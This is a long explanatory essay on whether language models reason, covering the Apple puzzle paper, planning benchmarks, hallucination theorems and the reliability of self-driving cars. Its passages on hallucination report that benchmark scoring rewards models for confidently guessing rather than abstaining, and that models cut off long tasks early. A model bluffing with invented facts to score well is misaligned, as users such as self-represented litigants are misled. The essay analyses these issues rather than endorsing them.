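One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2^n − 1, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. The last column below shows how often a model would produce a perfect list if it had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

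| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

### The objections

The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves takes up a small fraction of the 64,000-token limit. Marcus made this point within days in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen's own corrected calculation agrees with it. Many critics of the paper said that the models had simply run out of tokens. They were right about the largest puzzles, because at 13 discs the list alone would exceed the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 discs from a revised version.

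Lawsen's alternative explanation is that the models deliberately cut their answers short. One model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* quotes a similar observation by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, that models often decide early on that hundreds of steps are too many and refuse to start. This would explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles, but not why they made wrong moves. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

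Random errors explain some of the collapse. If a model makes a mistake every 40 to 100 moves, as these did on the larger towers, it will almost never finish 1,023 moves correctly. But the same error rate would also spoil between a quarter and a half of the five-disc solutions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of those right. So the models became less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, which we wouldn't expect of someone simply following the procedure. Perhaps they had seen the short solutions often enough to have memorized them.

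Lawsen was right that part of the River Crossing test was impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not finding one. They kept only the smaller puzzles in their revised version, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which understates the problem. The result for three pairs still stands. That puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong around the fourth. Output length can't explain this, because the same model could write out 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer on the web, which fits Marcus's old argument that networks do worse on unfamiliar cases.

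The prompt in the Blocks World test required a solution with the fewest moves, which is much harder to find than just any solution, but the checker accepted any solution. The point of collapse also depended on the settings, so it was not a fixed limit of the model. DeepSeek-R1 began to fail at four blocks when it always chose the most probable token, but not until 30 when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

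Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disc tower, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not show understanding. Marcus adds that code is symbolic, so this success supports hybrid systems. Both replies have some force, but the result indicates that the models could produce the procedure and could not reliably work through its steps themselves, which would also explain why including it in the prompt did not help.

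The most widely shared objection to the Apple paper was written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Lawsen, and an early version got the number of tokens per move wrong. Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* shows the critics' delight that this popular rebuttal was an error-ridden joke, as its creator had admitted. But the rebuttal was right that the River Crossing puzzles were impossible.

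### From a collapse to a knockout

Shojaee and colleagues caution, in a limitations section near the end of their paper, that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent real-world reasoning. The title calls the models' thinking an illusion, and the abstract reports a "complete accuracy collapse". Marcus then wrote an essay that Communications of the ACM reposted as *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. More than 150,000 people read it in his newsletter within days, and the *Guardian* published an adaptation under a headline about billion-dollar AIs that break down over puzzles a child can do.

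Children can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three or four discs, and the models could too. The models failed with eight or more discs, which requires at least 255 moves without a mistake, and few children would manage that in their heads. The headline contrasted children's success on the easy puzzle with the models' failure on the hard one. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it warranted, and attributed this to a title that appealed to people who already believed language models were overhyped.

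Marcus's own argument was narrower than the headline. *Seven replies* mainly concludes that nobody can trust language models to run algorithms as the problems become more complex and less familiar, and the data support that for the models of early 2025. He accepts that people struggle with long puzzles too, but replies that machines should do better, as calculators do. That is a reasonable standard for a tool but a strange one for deciding whether something can reason, because nobody concludes that people can't reason just because calculators are better at long division.

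He also rightly points out that when a model solves six discs but fails at eight, its users get no warning. If a larger model solves eight, they still won't know where it will fail.

In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a response to the paper and to a tweet by Marcus, Lawrence Chan of METR objected to how both sides had framed the question. The news site The Decoder summarises him as rejecting the choice between real thinking and rote memorisation, because people and machines both do most of their reasoning somewhere in between. The puzzle results fit that description fairly well, since the models did more than recall memorised answers but lacked a dependable procedure.

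### The robot study

In April 2026, Marcus announced that a new study had vindicated Apple. He wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the study showed robot-control models also work fine on small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but break down on larger ones, while a hybrid generalises far better.

The study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), compared two systems for controlling a simulated robot arm, using numbered blocks in place of discs. One was π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. The other was a hybrid in which a symbolic planner worked out the sequence of moves, and small neural networks located the blocks and carried out each move.

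The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle in 95% of attempts, while the better of two versions of π0 solved it in 34%. Neither system had practised the full four-block puzzle, which the hybrid solved in 78% of attempts and both versions of π0 failed every time. The hybrid had learned from 50 short demonstrations of stacking, while π0 had learned from 300 longer recordings. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* adds that the hybrid trained in 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used about 1% of the energy.

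These are good results for the hybrid, but they hardly bear on Apple's paper. With a success rate of 34% on a seven-move puzzle, π0 was already doing badly on the small version. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to guess the rules from the recordings, whereas Apple's models had the rules in their prompts. The other version received a correct plan, one move at a time, from an outside planner. It still failed every attempt with four blocks, and since it had no planning to do, it must have failed at moving them. Marcus himself says that the hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

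### Planning

Marcus says Subbarao Kambhampati was perhaps the first to find that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, failed in the way Apple described. Kambhampati's group had been testing language models on planning since 2022. In a planning task, a model receives a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. A program can check the answer exactly. The group also replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner but ruined the scores of early language models.

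By 2026 the best models had overtaken the symbolic planners on one demanding test. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. The language models could not run code or use any other tools. The table shows how many tasks each system solved when the tasks used ordinary names and when random strings replaced those names.

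| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |

The tasks were much harder than the older ones. The block-stacking puzzles in PlanBench, the benchmark from Kambhampati's group, have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps, while those in the new set have up to 477 blocks. For one elevator problem, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. Elevator plans are repetitive, so the comparison favors GPT-5, but the plan rules out a general inability to write a thousand correct steps in a row.

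Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, so it may have relied on memory, but recognition explains little of its success. In the four domains where it never recognised the puzzle, it solved only seven fewer of the 141 tasks than it did without the random strings.

The conclusion that language models cannot plan is out of date, but some of Kambhampati's complaint about reliability still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks, and a user without a checking program would not know which ones. The symbolic planner solved nearly twice as many of the planetary rover tasks as Gemini did. Symbolic planners also need only one processor, often finish in seconds, and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

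### Multiplication and facts in reverse

Multiplication is an older example. In *Math is hard* (October 2023), Marcus discussed MathGLM, a network with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, and did worse on larger numbers. Marcus concluded that it generalised by similarity to its training examples and had never learned what multiplication is.

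The first part of Marcus's conclusion fits the decline, but the 85% is more impressive than he allows. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so even if every training example had been one of them, the network would have seen fewer than 1%. Remembering similar problems would rarely give all nine or ten digits of a new answer. MathGLM had apparently learned much of a procedure but applied it unreliably. That makes it useless as a calculator, as Marcus says, but doesn't show that the network had no grasp of multiplication.

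In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and co-authors studied multiplication and other tasks with many steps. As Mirzadeh and colleagues summarise it, the full set of steps appeared in the training data much more often for right answers than for wrong ones. According to Lawsen, Dziri's team also argued that small errors accumulate over a long answer until failure is almost certain. That argument assumes the model never notices and corrects its mistakes, but companies later trained reasoning models to catch and fix them.

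The reversal curse, which Berglund and co-authors named in 2023, is closer to a missing ability. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Models trained on facts about invented people showed the same gap. However, a model could reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so it could make the inference but couldn't retrieve the stored fact from the other direction.

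### What the written reasoning is for

In August 2025 researchers at Arizona State University asked in the title of a paper whether chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, is a mirage. They trained small models on artificial problems and found, according to Goedecke, that performance fell noticeably when a problem needed slightly more steps than the training examples or when its format changed a little. Brief extra training fixed each failure, but not the others. The researchers concluded that the models copy patterns of reasoning from their training data.

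Other controlled experiments with small networks had found much the same. Goedecke doubts that a toy model can support conclusions about large ones, partly because he thinks reasoning probably depends on language, which these models did not have. In the paper's example from a commercial model, Google's Gemini reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. When The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reported on the paper, its writer tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right.

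When Quanta Magazine asked researchers about reasoning models in July 2026, nobody disputed that the models produce significant and accurate results, but they disagreed about how. Melanie Mitchell said that writing out the steps improves the answers, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that one can often remove much of it. Several experiments support this. Kambhampati's group replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones and found that performance on a formal task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes work as well as words. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

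These experiments show that the text is a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. They do not rule out reasoning, which may happen in the network's internal activity while it produces the text. Kambhampati's hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the extra text helps the model find a plausible answer, much as people mumble to jog their memory. He considers the question open, and described the recent mathematical results as wondrous.

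Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the earlier Apple results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. OpenAI sells those models and he gave no figures, though the planning results make a large improvement easy to believe. Researchers on the other side also accepted that failures in small or older models may not carry over to the newest ones.

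Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group had published results similar to Apple's, said that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. An unreliable model is still useful when a program can check its answers and reject the wrong ones, as in planning or formal mathematics. Mitchell worries about tasks without such a check. If a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, its past successes are weak evidence that it will get the next case right, and outside mathematics and code there is often no quick way to check.

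## Is hallucination an unfixable property of language models?

Outside mathematics and code, many of the errors users encounter are false statements of fact. Marcus traces these to how neural networks store what they learn. A network fits one set of weights to all its training data instead of keeping a separate record for each person or thing, so it can attribute what it learns about one person to others who resemble them.

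*Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (Marcus, 2025) gives two examples. In 2023 a reader sent Marcus a chatbot's claim that Marcus had a pet chicken called Henrietta. He doesn't, but he thinks the model may have confused him with another Gary, Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in the title. In the second example, Google's AI Overviews wrote a short biography of the comedian Harry Shearer. It correctly said that he voiced characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it got the bass player's name wrong and called Shearer British, though he is from Los Angeles. Marcus attributes the nationality error to how often "British actor" appears in text about actors and comedians, which makes the phrase a likely continuation.

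Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because Marcus did not look inside either model. In *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*, he quotes Geoffrey Hinton's objection that networks store weights, not text, and so cannot be pasting together things they have read. This objection hardly affects the argument about blending, because Marcus attributes the blending to shared weights.

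A language model holds some information about which of its statements are doubtful, even when it states them all with the same confidence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites several studies that detected hallucinations using only the model itself, from its internal activity, its probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. These findings cast doubt on another of Marcus's claims, in *Humans versus Machines*, that language models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood".

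### What did Marcus warn about in 2001?

According to Marcus's newsletter, he has warned about hallucinations in neural networks since 2001. Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, describes training a small network on facts about 16 people and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned this, but it also identified 11 of the other 15 people as winners. A network built by Rumelhart and Todd made similar mistakes about animals. After learning that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, it also classified the penguin as a fish, with gills and scales.

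Both networks pass their input through hidden units that respond to combinations of features. People who share features activate many of the same hidden units, so changing the weights for Esther also changes the output for people like her. In the passage closest to the modern complaint about hallucination, Marcus also observed that such a network does not distinguish learned facts from inferred ones when it retrieves them. He proposed storing each fact separately and leaving inference to another mechanism, and suggested that the mind might keep a database with one record per individual.

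The book therefore described the mechanism that Marcus now blames for hallucination. It is less impressive as a warning about language models, because it is about the human mind, has no index entry for hallucination, and discusses networks that answered questions about only a handful of people or animals.

The order of training was also part of the problem, because the network learned about Esther's win separately, after everything else. Other researchers had already fixed the penguin errors by mixing the new facts with the old ones. Marcus called this implausible because each repetition of the penguin facts required going over all 56 others again, and people do not learn that way. But engineers can train a language model on a mixture of everything at once, so his objection about human learning does not apply to it.

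### A question that every model gets wrong

Three formal results come up in arguments about whether hallucination is inevitable, and they prove different things. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the broadest of them using diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Xu and his co-authors put all the models of some kind in a numbered list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. They number all possible questions too. Then they define an imaginary world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. With yes-or-no questions, the list might begin like this:

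| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model in the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. A second version of the proof makes the right answer to each question differ from the answers of every model up to that point in the list, so each model is wrong infinitely often. The list can be a single model at each stage of its training, so the result extends to any model that a computer can run.

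The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on chatbots. It applies to every computer program, including databases and the hybrid systems that Marcus recommends, so it gives no reason to prefer those hybrids to language models. Xu and colleagues also count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including arithmetic errors and even "I don't know". They choose the correct answers after seeing the models' answers, in order to contradict them. Nothing connects these chosen answers to real birthdays or court cases, or to the questions people actually ask.

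The proof also doesn't imply that errors are common. A calculator that failed only on powers of ten would fail on infinitely many numbers, but on only seven of the whole numbers up to a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in reply to results of this kind.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala study how often a language model must err if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text.

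Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So if the text continued, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays had not appeared before. A calibrated model has to reproduce this rate, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will also be about such people. It can't work out their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

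For a training set of n documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is small if false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for statements about who ate what, where and why. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 0.82, so the formula sets no useful minimum error rate in the example above. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) later proved a better version. With 100 million training examples, perfect calibration and a once-only share of 20%, that version implies an error rate of at least 18% on birthdays. The paper also proved that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the once-only share.

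The original bound depends on assumptions about the statements missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound becomes vacuous.

More data may not solve the problem, because larger collections of text also contain more obscure facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. This supports Marcus's view that scaling alone won't remove hallucinations, but not his explanation for them. The theorem doesn't involve overlapping weights or predicting one word at a time. A system with a perfect record of everyone in its training data would make the same errors if it had to produce calibrated text, because it would have no record of people missing from that data.

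The theorem also gives no reason for a model to get repeated facts wrong, or facts that follow a rule, such as the results of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggest that models may do so because they lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Marcus's blending is another possible cause. Either way, Kalai and Vempala see a case for letting the model consult a database while it writes, even one built entirely from its training data. This resembles the database of records that Marcus says language models lack.

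### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and his 2025 co-authors extended the argument to errors of all kinds by comparing the writing of true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from accurate text and half are random falsehoods, and the task is to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

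error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements mislabelled) − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, and it will mislabel about half the test statements. Its error rate when it states such birthdays itself is then close to 100%.

The argument requires δ to be small, and ordinary training keeps it small. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This reasoning applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

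A model can mislabel a statement because it lacks knowledge, but also because it is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. The two models probably had similar training data, so the error came from the model, and a better model removed it. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, or from questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as how to decrypt a well-encrypted message.

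Kalai and his co-authors reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable in general. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

### Why guessing pays

If models can abstain, it is puzzling that finished products still make things up. Kalai and his co-authors blame the way researchers score models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is better unless p is zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

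Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four more right and scores 64. The second model scores higher even though it made 36 false statements and the first made none.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from answering is

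p − k × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The table shows the expected score from answering. Where it is negative, abstaining is better.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
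| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the model that abstains still scores 60 and the one that guesses drops to 28. Kalai and his co-authors want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

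The calculation is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. Kalai and his co-authors did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much its errors would fall. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI, which can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public benchmarks score them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares language models to students who bluff in exams. Marcus objects to such comparisons because models have no egos or intentions. But the argument doesn't depend on models having either, since training by reward strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

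### What abstaining costs

A model can escape both lower bounds by saying "I don't know", which neither counts as a falsehood. It then stops being calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because people who write about someone's birthday normally give the date. OpenAI found a related change in GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning but matched less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala think this happened because reducing hallucinations makes a model less calibrated. That is a problem, because a model needs a good estimate of its own accuracy to know when to abstain.

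Abstaining also withholds some right answers. In the example above, the cautious model gives up only four right answers to avoid 36 wrong ones. But if a model is 80% sure of each of 40 answers and the threshold is 90%, it withholds 32 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

Kalai and his co-authors report that other theorists have proved a more general trade-off: for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

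Searching the web gives a model facts that it would otherwise have to guess or leave out. Kalai and his co-authors accept that search reduces hallucinations but deny that it eliminates them. If the search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count the letters in a word.

### How often do models make things up?

None of this measures how often the models people use are wrong. Kalai and his co-authors give some small examples from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. This supports what Marcus had told Hoffmann, that nobody can instruct a language model not to hallucinate and expect it to obey. Three popular chatbots, none of them using web search, also gave the wrong title and year for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, though one named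 the right university.

Answering questions should be much easier for a model that has the source text. Marcus cites a study from around the same time in which various models were given CNN articles and asked 60 questions about them. The models hallucinated on between 15% and 60% of the questions. These figures are rough, since 15% of 60 questions is only nine wrong answers. But the result is more damaging than the mistakes about Kalai, because the theorems don't explain it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a text in front of it, since it could check its answers against the text and discard any that failed. Google's system similarly got Shearer's biography wrong, even though most of the correct information was on the first screen of his Wikipedia page.

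Marcus reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. This can be consistent with DeepSeek-R1's success at counting letters, because a model can count the Ds in a word by reasoning step by step, but it can't work out a birthday it never learned. If o3's training also rewarded right answers without penalising wrong ones, it would have encouraged guessing, as Kalai and his co-authors would predict.

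People have relied on such answers in court filings. In an early case from 2023, lawyers had to pay $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases. By mid-June 2026, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing*, a running catalogue contained 1,633 court filings with hallucinated material, and most of the growth had come since early 2025. The total is not an error rate, because it would rise if more people used chatbots for legal work, or if judges and opposing lawyers got better at spotting fake citations, even while the models improved. But it does show that the problem persisted in practice, and that many users either don't know about it or don't check.

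Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database of these cases for Stanford's law school and whom Willison quoted in October 2025. She points out that many Americans cannot afford a lawyer and depend on free or cheap AI tools instead. A real court decision can usually be looked up, so a model with access to legal records could catch these errors before the user saw them.

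## What do the delays to self-driving cars show about rare situations?

A driverless car has to act at once on whatever is in front of it, without the time a lawyer has to look up a citation before relying on it. Critics of deep learning have long pointed to driving as evidence that neural networks do badly on unfamiliar cases. Companies promised self-driving cars for around 2018 to 2020 and missed those dates by years. But by autumn 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week with nobody at the wheel.

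### The long tail

Most driving is easy because the same situations come up again and again. The difficulty is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. It then meets an odd situation about every thousand miles. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles has met about 100,000 odd situations, but more than 90% of those it meets next will be of a kind it has never seen. Even after a billion miles, more than a third will be new.

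The argument also assumes that a pattern-matching system will fail in new situations. Marcus's example in the Nautilus essay is a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the sign, which was out of its usual place, nor the person partly hidden behind it, and the human driver had to take over.

How much rare situations matter depends on what counts as new. A car that slows down for any unidentified object in its path doesn't need separate training on mattresses, ladders and cows. The argument therefore depends on how well networks generalise, which the experiments on small networks did not settle.

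Still, the long tail explains why an impressive demonstration can come many years before a reliable product. If a car gets through 99.9% of miles without help, it will finish a ten-mile demonstration unaided 99% of the time. But someone who drove the same car 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about 12 times.

Marcus wrote in the same essay that impressive language systems "often fall into the same trap", and gave GPT-3's story about the fatal juice as his example. A chatbot can likewise do well in a demonstration and then fail on the odd questions that come up when millions of people use it.

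### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through any one mile without a death, R, was 0.9999999891. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, its chance of going n miles without a death would be R multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

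R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

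By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure. This does not meet RAND's standard, because the formula allows no deaths, whoever caused them. Waymo publishes no separate death rate because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, about four million miles a week, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up much faster.

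### How small errors add up

The same multiplication applies to any long task in which one mistake ruins the result, such as the Tower of Hanoi. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

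Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but a system that usually failed at 100-step tasks will now usually complete them. This arithmetic supports the critics when reliability has stopped improving, and their opponents when it is still rising.

The table doesn't account for self-correction. If a system notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its success rate per step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The calculation's accuracy for a given task therefore depends largely on whether mistakes can be caught in time.

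### The forecasts and what happened

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

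Other companies gave up. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the victim along the road. General Motors suspended the service that year and disbanded the company in December 2024.

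The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) judged that events had "ultimately validated" the sceptics. Marcus went further in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), writing that there was "still no commercial rollout" after more than $100 billion of investment. He was wrong about the rollout. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, dates Waymo's public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

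Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored himself every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Brooks's prediction for US driverless taxis | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Services in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025, with cars used only as taxis |
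| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026 |

Brooks was much closer than the executives, but he did better on how slowly the taxis would spread than on when they would first work. On a plain reading, his dates for the first and third predictions were too late, the third by about eight years. "No earlier than" is also a safe forecast, because it counts as correct even if the event never happens.

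Brooks does not accept that reading, because people still help Waymo's cars remotely. In 2025 he added a category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he had predicted for later but are not quite what the industry promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from summer 2026, he relaxed the standard for his 50-city forecast to include services with remote helpers. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

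### How safe are the cars now?

California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Several studies have compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the early comparison that Kusano and co-authors at Waymo published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison based on insurance claims.

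| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and co-authors | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer crashes with injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer crashes with injuries |
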